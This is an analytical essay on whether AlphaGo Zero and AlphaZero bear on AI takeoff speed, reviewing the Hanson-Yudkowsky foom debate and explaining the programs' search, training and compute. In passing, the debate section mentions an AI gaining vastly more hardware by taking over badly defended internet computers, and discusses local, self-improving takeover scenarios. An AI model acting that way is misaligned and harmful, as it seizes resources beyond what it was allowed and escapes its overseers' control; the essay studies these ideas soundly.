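# AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as evidence about how fast AI could take off

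## The takeoff question and the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In October 2017, DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind reported that it had learned from the rules alone, without human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A successor called AlphaZero soon did much the same in chess and in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The results mattered beyond games because they bore on an older argument about how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

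Writers on AI call that transition a takeoff. Takeoff speed covers both how quickly the transition happens and how far one system or project pulls ahead of the rest of the world during it. In the extreme scenario, called foom, one AI system gains so much ability so fast that it outmatches everyone else combined.

The best-known argument over foom took place in blog posts in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts with some of the comments and a few later pieces.

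### Fast, local, self-improving

The word "takeoff" combines three separate questions: how fast AI's abilities grow, whether the growth happens in one place, and whether it requires AI to improve itself.

Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean a takeoff that lasted weeks or hours and produced a system able to develop, in a short time, technology that would take people decades. Ten days after writing that, he conceded that takeoff might take two years but said his argument would still hold. A 2 GHz processor core performs about 10^15 operations in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century. He considered this whole range narrow and saw no particular reason for a self-improving machine to fall within it.

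Hanson saw history as a few long stretches of steady growth broken by three sudden jumps in the growth rate, and he thought another jump could come, so he was not a gradualist in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky understood him to expect that the world economy would double every month or so after such a jump, compared with around every two decades today. But Hanson denied that the jump would be local. He expected the gains to spread through a whole economy of firms and machines, as the gains from farming and industry had, and he saw little chance of one computer in one laboratory keeping them. Yudkowsky himself noted that Hanson was unusual in objecting to "local", when most critics objected to "fast".

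Most of Yudkowsky's case relied on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that makes AI better, so that each gain speeds the next. But he also listed other routes to a sudden leap. A slowly improving AI might gain thousands of times more hardware by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers on the internet. He also cited humans, who had far surpassed other primates without any creature rewriting its own brain.

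### Growth that feeds on itself

Yudkowsky based his argument on optimisation, which he defined as hitting small targets in a large space of possibilities, as evolution does when it produces a cat. He argued that through Earth's history, whatever did the optimising stayed roughly the same while its products accumulated. Cats do not redesign natural selection, and science, a product of human brains, has not yet redesigned the brain. He thought an AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern, because it would be changing the system that does the optimising.

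He illustrated this with a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $25,000 over fifty years, while one who reinvests it at the same rate gains about $105,000. Steady growth is $y = mt$. If the growth rate is proportional to what has already accumulated, then $dy/dt = my$, and the solution is the exponential $e^{mt}$. Human knowledge already grows roughly exponentially while brains stay the same, so Yudkowsky expected much steeper growth once the brains improved too.

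Yudkowsky did not think an AI's ability to improve itself guaranteed an explosion. A compiler (a program that translates code into fast machine instructions) can speed itself up once by compiling its own code, but then improves no further. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 and that could modify its own rules of thumb, made some progress and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a pile of uranium. If each neutron sets off 0.9994 more, the reaction dies out, and if it sets off 1.0006 more, the reaction grows until something stops it. He expected AI either to stall or to explode, because he thought steady improvement at a pace people could follow would need an improbably exact balance.

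Hanson answered that feedback loops are everywhere. More people produce more inventions, which feed more people, and cheaper transport allows more specialised industry, which makes better transport. Economists know many such loops, yet the economy as a whole has still grown at a steady exponential rate with rare jumps. He wrote that anyone can get an explosion on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything that slows them down, much as a start-up can always produce a sales forecast shaped like a hockey stick. He also thought it absurd to claim what he reckoned was more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years of work to reach the critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude of growth before the AI had advanced nanotechnology.

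The equation cannot settle this, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he called his predictions qualitative. The term $my$ assumes that doubling ability doubles the rate of improvement. If the term is $m\sqrt{y}$ instead, doubling ability speeds up research by only about 40 percent, and ability grows with the square of time, without stalling or exploding. The outcome depends on how quickly the returns to greater ability diminish.

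Yudkowsky's evidence on that point was a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95 percent of their DNA, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, yet only humans build rockets. Evolution produced this difference in a few million years without any sign that further gains were becoming harder. If evolution's blind search met no barrier on the way to human intelligence, he saw no reason to expect one just above it, given how many flaws human thinking still has.

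Hanson thought the inference from two brain sizes was far too hasty, and he explained the gap differently. Yudkowsky recalled in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that Hanson attributed the human advantage to a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate culture. Hanson still held this view in 2019, when he told AI Impacts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that language and culture came from several modest changes in the brain. He added that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view. The chimpanzee is a single case, and both explanations fit it. Yudkowsky claimed only that it "lightly suggests" a threshold.

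### Architecture or content

Hanson and Yudkowsky used "architecture" to mean the general design of a mind, and "content" to mean the knowledge and special-purpose parts it accumulates. If a mind's abilities come mostly from its architecture, a small team with the right idea could leap ahead, but if they come mostly from content, no team could get far without slowly collecting a great deal of it.

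Hanson cited Lenat, who wrote EURISKO. Lenat concluded from that program that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little, and he went on to found Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form that a computer can reason with. Hanson thought the lesson reasonable, and he called the idea that one could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design "pure fantasy". In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities. New York works well, he argued, because thousands of details fit together, and nobody expects a genius with a theory of cities to build one that makes it obsolete.

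Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would play exactly as before, but Cyc would be left with a few simple mathematical objects. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin anyone's conversation. Yudkowsky saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things, and he thought a well-designed mind should need less data than a human does.

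Michael Vassar, a commenter, had observed that people's chess rank seems to rise in step with the hours they study, while a search program needs exponentially more computing to improve over the same range. Yudkowsky found this natural because Deep Blue searched the raw tree of possible moves, while Kasparov searched among regularities he had already found in the game.

Two details complicate the contrast between architecture and content. First, Hanson counted as content anything built into a system that helps it direct its attention well, including the expectations a baby inherits through its genes. A program that starts with no facts about its subject could still rely a good deal on content in that sense. Second, Yudkowsky did not have neural networks in mind when he argued for architecture. In one of his anecdotes, he is asked whether he is using them and answers "emphatically not". His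 reason was that a builder who does not know why a system works cannot tell what it will do. He hoped for deep insights of the kind behind Bayesian networks, which represent cause and effect in terms of probability. So neither man was backing the approach that later came to dominate the field, large neural networks trained on a great deal of data.

### One project or a whole economy

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve its other tools. The company plans to keep these improvements to itself until it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade someone to invest in it, then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could be used to make better tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing.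 By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had scattered. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart and the first humans flabbergasting. A computer mouse does not redesign its user's brain, and he thought that kind of feedback was the difference between the two cases.

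Hanson also listed factors that widen or narrow a technology leader's advantage. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once helps a competitor win again. It shrinks when rivals can see and copy what the leader does, when they share standards, and when firms buy their inputs from one another. Early humans kept their advantage because useful genes could not cross to chimpanzees. Farming and industrial innovations spread to rivals, and Hanson expected AI innovations to spread as well.

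Yudkowsky replied by pointing to how AI programmers worked in 2008. Someone writing a new chess program could get a database of stored games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess. Each program did its own learning, in an internal form that other programs couldn't use. An improvement to one system's code would therefore mostly stay in that system, and human brains could not use it at all. Hanson thought this described a young field. He argued that new technologies begin with many incompatible styles and then settle on standards, and that inventors who insist on starting from scratch rarely beat groups that share. On the evidence of 2008, Yudkowsky had described the field correctly, though Hanson had better precedents for how fields change.

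### What each view leads one to expect

Neither man was forecasting game programs, but their views do point in different directions about what a powerful new AI system should look like.

In Yudkowsky's view, an advanced AI could be fairly simple, because a few deep ideas matter most. One laboratory could build it, and others might struggle to catch up. It would not need much of what people had already worked out, because a good learner can rediscover that for itself. Hanson pictured an AI with many parts that improves in small steps and depends on what other groups have made. He told Yudkowsky that builders would have to find a way to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". He would expect any leader's advantage to be modest and short-lived.

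Yudkowsky also described outcomes that should not happen if he was right. Programmers should not be able to push an AI that does little to modify itself smoothly up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then a little beyond, without an explosion. Nor should the world fill with specialised AIs that each have human-like common sense in their own field and trade skills with the rest. He offered this second outcome as his best guess at Hanson's scenario and warned that he might have it wrong. These predictions concern general intelligence, so a program that plays one game does not test them directly. Yudkowsky had said explicitly that a machine could beat people at chess in a specialised, inhuman way, as Deep Blue did, without having a whole mind. Strength at a board game was therefore compatible with both views. How a program gained its strength, and who else could do the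 same, would be better evidence.

By mid-2017, Go programs had surpassed human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that programs had taken two years to go from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far above any human. But the AlphaGo that played Lee was first trained on the games of human experts before it improved by other means. It used a policy network to propose promising moves and a value network to estimate who was winning. Both were neural networks, and a search procedure used them to look ahead. In the summer of 2017, someone who stressed the importance of accumulated content could still point out that the best Go programs had started from a record of human play built up over centuries.

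## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned, and what their papers reported

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, did not learn from records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) reports that the program's training began from random settings.

AlphaGo Zero was also a simpler program. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's public announcement, wrote that it dropped the earlier versions' separate policy and value networks, some hand-made descriptions of the board, and rollouts, which are quick games that the program plays out to the end to see who wins. Human games had mattered to the older design even during a match. The blogger milesvant explains in *AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero* that the original AlphaGo had one policy network that imitated human players and a stronger one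 that had then improved through self-play. Its search played better with the imitator, perhaps because that network suggested a wider range of moves.

### One network and one search

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings, its parameters, which training changes little by little. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position $s$ and produces two outputs:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

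Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The policy $p$ is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The value $v$ estimates the outcome, from −1 (the player to move loses) to +1 (that player wins). The input is a stack of seventeen grids the size of the board. Eight show the player's stones in each of the last eight positions, eight show the opponent's, and one shows whose turn it is. The network needs the history because Go forbids repeating a position.

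The policy could pick moves by itself, but AlphaGo Zero uses the network to steer Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by repeatedly extending the most promising lines of play and averaging the results. The full tree of possible games is too large to search. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical, put it at around $361^{300}$ branches in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*. The policy makes the tree narrower by picking out a few plausible moves, and the value makes it shallower by letting the program judge a position without playing on to the end.

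For every move $a$ in a position $s$, the search stores three numbers. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network assigned to the move, $N(s,a)$ is how many times the search has tried it, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions it led to.

In each round of search, called a simulation, the program starts from the current position and chooses moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position once, giving a value for the position and a probability for each possible next move. The program then goes back up the path, adds one to each $N$, and updates each $Q$ to include the new value. The value changes sign from one level to the next because one player's gain is the other's loss.

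At each step down the tree, the program chooses the move with the highest score under this rule:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \right]$$

The $Q$ term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. It grows slowly as the total number of visits rises, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus.

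Suppose $c = 1$ and a position has three possible moves, which the search has visited nine times in total, so the square root of the total is 3.

| Move | P | Q | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.45 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

The search visits B next. The network rates A twice as likely as B to be the right move, but the eight visits to A have returned a lower average value than the one visit to B. If this visit to B returns a value of −0.4, B's average falls to −0.1 and its score to about 0.22. Move C then has the highest score, at 0.32 against 0.31 for A, and gets its first visit. If the visit to B returns +0.6 instead, B's score rises to about 0.72 and the search visits B again.

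AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them, which kept the games varied. After that, it always played the most visited move. DeepMind mixed random noise into the probabilities at the top of the search tree so that the search might try any move, though it could still reject bad ones.

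### Why the search can teach the network

Each position in a finished self-play game leaves a training example with three parts: the position $s$, the search's distribution of visits over moves $\pi$, and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity, the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

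The first term is large when the network's value is far from the actual result. The second is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search visited often. The third discourages very large parameters, which helps to stop the network memorising its examples. (The $c$ here is a different constant from the one in the selection rule.)

If the search over the three moves above stops after its second look at B, A has eight visits, B has two and C has none, so the search's distribution is 0.8, 0.2 and 0. With the network's original guess of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second term is about 0.65. If the network's probabilities matched the search's, the term would be about 0.50, its lowest possible value. Training therefore moves probability from B and C to A.

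The search's distribution is a better target than the network's own guess because the guess comes from a single look at one position, while the search examines hundreds of positions that could follow. The search starts from the network's guess and shifts its visits towards the moves that still look strong. Searching raised the final network's Elo rating to 5,185, from 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75 percent of the time.

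Once the network has learned to predict the search's choices, the next search starts from a better guess and looks further ahead with the same amount of computation. Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, an old method that alternates between evaluating a strategy and improving it.

The original AlphaGo's self-play training made all the winner's moves more likely and all the loser's moves less likely, although winners make mistakes and losers often play well. The search instead gives a separate correction for every move, regardless of who won. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this avoids the problem of working out which of many actions led to the result.

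Jang said that the search usually improves on the network's guess in practice, but nothing guarantees it. If the value estimates are wrong, the search spreads the errors up the tree and can produce a worse distribution over moves than the network's own. At the start of training, the estimates are close to random and the search adds very little. The program can still learn from the results of finished games, most easily from positions near the end, when the board is almost full. The search then carries good estimates back to earlier positions, so the program needs to see endings. AlphaGo Zero resigned hopeless games to save computing, but DeepMind switched resignation off in a tenth of the games to check that the program was not giving up games it could have won. Jang recommends doing the same to keep finished positions in the training data.

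As a further safeguard, DeepMind tested the newest network every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced the best one only if the newest won more than 55 percent of the games. The best network produced self-play games in batches of 25,000, and training drew on the latest 500,000 games.

### Three days and forty days of Go

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in the three-day run. After 36 hours, its rating passed that of AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero, running on one machine, beat AlphaGo Lee, running on many, by 100 games to 0. The match used the same conditions as Lee's match in Seoul, with two hours of thinking time for each side.

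DeepMind then trained a second AlphaGo Zero from scratch for about 40 days, with a network of 40 processing blocks instead of 20. It played 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the result in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 3,739 |
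| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's final network without search | 3,055 |

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its Elo calculation, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo come out unrealistically high. In a separate match with two hours per player, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. The 327-point gap between their ratings predicts a score of about 87 percent for AlphaGo Zero.

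Master is the more informative opponent because it used the same network design, training method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts. It was already 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, so most of the progress between March 2016 and October 2017 came while DeepMind was still using human data. Leaving that data out accounts for at most a modest part of the gain.

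Another experiment suggests that much of the gain came from the network's design. DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of self-play games, so that only their design differed. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition in which each block adds its output to its input, improved AlphaGo's play by more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added roughly another 600, partly because a single network runs faster, but mainly because training it for both jobs leads it to learn features useful for both.

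The paper also compares self-play with learning from human games. DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. On professional games from another collection, it predicted the human move 54.3 percent of the time, against 49.0 percent for the network trained by self-play for three days. Yet the self-play program defeated the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The self-play network was also better at predicting who won the professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, although a sentence in the author manuscript states the reverse.

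The human-trained network learned only from amateur games, so its comparison with AlphaGo Zero shows that self-play works better than imitating people, but not that human games are a bad place to start. AlphaGo Master, which started with human games and went on to self-play, came much closer to AlphaGo Zero.

### Which human ideas came back

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death (which groups of stones survive), influence and territory. By 70 hours, it played balanced games with several fights going on at once.

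During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the standard corner sequences, called joseki, that professionals use, but it later stopped using some of them. At ten hours, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. At 47 hours, it was an invasion at a point near the corner that professionals also play. The program later came to prefer a variation previously unknown to human players.

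AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from humans. Beginners learn early about ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Silver and colleagues call this surprising. One plausible reason is that each of the network's filters covers a small patch of the board, so the network has to combine many of them to follow a ladder across it.

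### The same method in chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero. A revised version with new matches appeared in *Science* a year later.

AlphaZero did not use the hand-made features, alpha-beta search or special search rules that the strongest chess and shogi programs had relied on for decades. Stockfish, the chess program it faced, scored positions with features such as pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish's alpha-beta search skipped lines that it could prove would not affect the choice, and it used many special rules to decide which lines to look at first and which to cut short.

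Chess suited the network less well than Go, where the rules are the same everywhere on the board and stones don't move. In chess, a pawn can only go forward, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and many games end in draws. AlphaZero therefore predicts the expected result, counting a draw as 0, instead of the chance of winning. It also drops AlphaGo Zero's practice of rotating and reflecting each position to get eight training examples. It no longer uses the 55 percent test and always plays with its newest network.

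The preprint and the 2018 paper give somewhat different results.

| Game | Program to pass | Hours to pass it, 2017 | Hours to pass it, 2018 | Match result, 2017 | Match result, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 | 4 | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 | 2 | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2 percent |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 | 30 | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero | won 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero |

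For Go, the full training run lasted 34 hours in the preprint and 13 days in the 2018 paper, though both runs had 700,000 training steps. The reported times therefore depend heavily on the computing set-up and mean little without it. In the 2018 paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report similar performance every time they repeated the training, which is some evidence that the result wasn't a lucky run.

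AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than its rivals. The 2018 paper reports about 60,000 per second in chess, against 60 million for Stockfish. The researchers say the network focused the search on the most promising lines. They also suggest that AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network, which sometimes misjudges a position badly. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so these errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search passes the largest error up to the top of the tree.

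As in Go, AlphaZero arrived at some human ideas and passed over others. At some point in its self-play, it often played each of the 12 most common human chess openings examined in the preprint. In shogi, it frequently played one of the two most popular human openings but rarely the other, departing from it on the first move.

AlphaZero's learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate program for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

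### The disputed match with Stockfish

The first chess match, which AlphaZero won 64–36 counting draws as half a point, drew immediate complaints. Each program had one minute per move. Stockfish 8 ran with 64 threads (parallel strands of computation) and a one-gigabyte hash table, the memory where it stores positions it has already analysed.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, commented on these conditions in a statement to Chess.com, which appeared in Doggers's report for the site, *AlphaZero Chess*, and which Pineta copied to a Lichess forum in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Romstad thought the scores were "not particularly meaningful" by themselves. He said Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when a position deserves extra time, which was useless with a fixed minute per move. He added that the version was a year old and that nobody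 had properly tested Stockfish with so many threads. Another critic, Camacho Collados, quoted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), found the fixed minute odd because most competitions give each player a total amount of time to manage.

The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. He still expected AlphaZero to win a fairer match, but by a smaller margin, according to Chess.com's report, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*.

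DeepMind's 2018 rematch addressed most of these points. The programs played 1,000 games, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the same set-up as in the computer chess championship it had won in 2016. The website chess24 described the new conditions as much more rigorous. AlphaZero won again. It also won by a large margin against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book, and it won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

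Nakamura was right on both counts. AlphaZero's score fell from 64 percent in the first match to about 57 percent in the second, which cut its Elo lead over Stockfish from about 100 points to about 50. The dispute makes the first match a weaker measure of AlphaZero's lead, but the rematch still supported the claim that a program could learn chess from its rules and beat the best existing engine.

### What DeepMind built in

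DeepMind's phrase "without human knowledge" means that no human games or hand-made advice about good play went into training. Silver and colleagues listed what AlphaGo Zero did start with:

- The complete rules of Go, which the search uses to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to know which moves are legal and to score finished games.
- Tromp–Taylor scoring, an exact version of the scoring rules that a computer can apply to any final position. Human scoring relies on the players agreeing which stones are dead.
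- A 19 × 19 grid as input, which matches the shape of the network to the shape of the board.
- The fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing that matters, and that the rules treat both colours alike apart from the points that White gets for going second.

All earlier Go programs used the rule of thumb that a player should not fill in the safe spaces inside its own groups, but AlphaGo Zero did not have even that.

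AlphaZero did not use the board symmetries, but it needed more detailed encodings. For chess, DeepMind described a move by its starting square and one of 73 types of movement, which makes 4,672 possible moves. The 73 types were 56 queen-like moves, eight knight moves and nine ways to promote a pawn to a lesser piece. The input also tracked castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress, which affect what moves are legal and when a game is drawn. A plain list of moves gave almost the same result after slightly slower training. DeepMind also cut off very long chess and shogi games and counted them as draws, and scaled the random noise to the typical number of legal moves.

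People designed the search, the residual network and the training procedure, and arranged the tuning. Much of what made the method work is therefore missing from the list of Go knowledge, because it isn't specific to Go. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used an automated optimiser to choose the search settings that made a network from a preliminary run play best, then tuned them again before the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. The 40-day run started with random parameters, but its search settings had been tuned using networks from earlier runs. AlphaZero used the same search settings in all three games. Besides the noise, the 2018 paper mentions only one difference between games, the schedule for the size of the training steps.

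Earlier programs had also learned through self-play, in games such as backgammon, checkers and chess. But they relied on hand-made features, on piece values that people had chosen, or on existing programs as opponents or sources of games. AlphaGo Zero was the first to reach the top level of play without any of these.

### Four chips to play, thousands to train

Accounts of AlphaGo Zero often say that it learned on four TPUs, the chips that Google designs for neural networks. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* gave this figure and quoted Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, marvelling that DeepMind had trained it "in 40 days, on four TPUs".

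The finished AlphaGo Zero program played on four TPUs. That figure is easy to mistake for its training hardware because Silver and Hassabis's announcement included a chart of the hardware behind each version: 176 graphics processors for AlphaGo Fan, 48 TPUs for AlphaGo Lee, and four TPUs each for Master and Zero. All of these figures refer to playing.

Training took much more hardware. The *Nature* paper mentions 64 graphics processors just for adjusting the network, not counting the hardware for the self-play games. Self-play also needed more than one machine. At 0.4 seconds per move, one machine playing one game at a time would have made about 650,000 moves in three days, while AlphaGo Zero finished 4.9 million games in that time.

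The AlphaZero preprint reports using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate the self-play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks. The 2018 paper gives 16 instead of 64 and adds that the chips were used "during training only". AlphaZero played its matches on four first-generation TPUs. Those four would have needed about seven months to generate the self-play games from the four hours of training it took to surpass Stockfish.

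## Yudkowsky's case: fast gains without self-improvement

Yudkowsky responded to DeepMind's announcement the same month with a short essay on what it meant for his old argument with Hanson. He began by listing AlphaGo Zero's merits, including that it used four TPUs. That figure covers only the hardware it played on, but his conclusions don't depend on it. He called the result "an element of evidence" for his position. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, was about as cautious in its newsletter, which referred to "supporting evidence."

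In the essay, Yudkowsky makes four inferences, about accumulated knowledge, a single laboratory's lead, the speed of progress and general AI. The Go result supports some of them much more directly than others.

### Doing without centuries of Go knowledge

Yudkowsky understood Hanson to see the need for accumulated knowledge as the main barrier to AI gaining ability in many fields at once. Go players had developed plenty of such knowledge over centuries, including joseki and tactics, and taught it to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better than the versions that had. Others drew a similar lesson for game programs, and Quanta Magazine (2018) described a trend among AI researchers towards not using human knowledge at all.

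The result is direct evidence that a program can reach the top level of Go without human game records. It is weaker evidence that dropping those records caused the improvement, because AlphaGo Master's rating shows that most of the gain came while DeepMind was still using human games.

AlphaGo Zero relied on knowledge that it learned by playing 4.9 million games and stored in its parameters. This knowledge is content in Hanson's sense, but the program did not inherit it from humans. This still counts against Hanson, who had told Yudkowsky that builders would need to pass on a good deal of what humans already knew. In Go, a program could develop its own substitute for that human knowledge in three days.

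The wider conclusion, that the need for accumulated knowledge does little to slow AI in general, also depends on AI being able to rediscover the knowledge of other fields about as easily. Everything about good play in Go follows from the rules, so a program with enough computing power can work it out again. Medicine has no comparable set of rules from which to work out which drugs are effective. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, but replied that people had still taken centuries to learn it.

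His comparison of centuries with three days also mixes two kinds of speed, one measured in calendar time and the other in games played. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days. A devoted player who finished ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so the program played about 27 lifetimes' worth, though a human professional also had teachers. The whole human tradition has surely played far more than 4.9 million games, and by that comparison the program needed little practice. Which comparison matters depends on the field, because an AI can easily play extra games of Go but cannot run extra clinical trials that way.

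### One laboratory ahead of the market

Hanson expected an economy of specialised firms in which fitting AI to a new task would take components from many companies, so one laboratory was unlikely to get far ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than such a system. If nobody else could build it, he wrote, the reason was either Google's TPUs, which other laboratories generally could not get, or DeepMind's skill in making existing ideas such as residual networks work, or both.

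AlphaGo Zero does show that a simple design can beat a complicated one, since merging the two networks was enough to make the program much stronger.

The evidence that a single laboratory can pull far ahead is weaker. The finished program had few parts, but the project depended on work done elsewhere. Residual networks came from image recognition, and Google supplied chips it had built for neural networks in general. Hanson's view also allowed for a leader with a modest, short-lived advantage. Both of Yudkowsky's explanations for DeepMind's lead are consistent with its being brief, since rivals can buy chips and learn to use published ideas.

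In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a lead might last because each AI system stores what it has learned in a form that other systems cannot use. AlphaGo Zero's parameters, for example, would have been useless to a program with a different design. But DeepMind described its method in *Nature*, and a rival who repeated the training would not need the parameters.

The argument from DeepMind's lead in Go to a local takeoff also requires that the lead would last and would help the leader get further ahead. Being the best at Go doesn't ensure either. In Yudkowsky's original scenario, the leading AI used its ability to gain still more ability, which AlphaGo Zero could not do.

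### Two years, with people making the improvements

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument for a fast takeoff relied mostly on recursive self-improvement. In 2017, he concluded from the two-year rise of Go programs that AI can make gains that look like foom without any self-improvement, a claim his earlier argument had not needed. People had improved and simplified the programs' design.

Yudkowsky's dates are correct, since AlphaGo first beat a professional, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the best human player, Ke Jie, at an Elo of about 3,700, roughly 1,500 points below AlphaGo Zero after forty days of training.

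Someone could object that self-play is itself self-improvement, since the network and the search make each other better. Yudkowsky compared the method to AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's idea of capability amplification, in which a system uses extra time or copies of itself to find better answers than it could give at once, then learns to give those answers directly.

But AlphaGo Zero did not change its learning rule, its search rule or the design of its network. DeepMind's staff made those changes between runs. Self-play also behaved differently from the runaway process that Yudkowsky described in 2008. The first run passed AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours, whereas the second run, with a larger network, took forty days to reach a rating about 1,450 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee's. On the Elo scale, progress slowed as the program got stronger, even though each improvement in the network fed into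 the next. Self-play is closer to his example of a compiler that compiles its own code, which gets a benefit and then stops, although the benefit in Go was enormous.

Yudkowsky was right that AlphaGo Zero's fast gain did not need recursive self-improvement, which refutes the claim that fast gains always need it. But one case cannot show how common such gains are, or whether they would occur in the abilities that matter for a takeoff. It also doesn't confirm that recursive self-improvement would be explosive, because AlphaGo Zero is not an example of it. At most, it suggests that the conclusion of the 2008 argument could be true even if the mechanism in that argument never occurred.

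### From Go to general AI

Yudkowsky's last inference is his most ambitious. He accepted that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI" and that humans have something it lacks. Hanson expected AI with human-like generality to improve slowly, one field at a time, with supplies from a large market. Yudkowsky argued that if Hanson were right, AI without this generality should look at least as slow and piecemeal, and that AlphaGo Zero did not.

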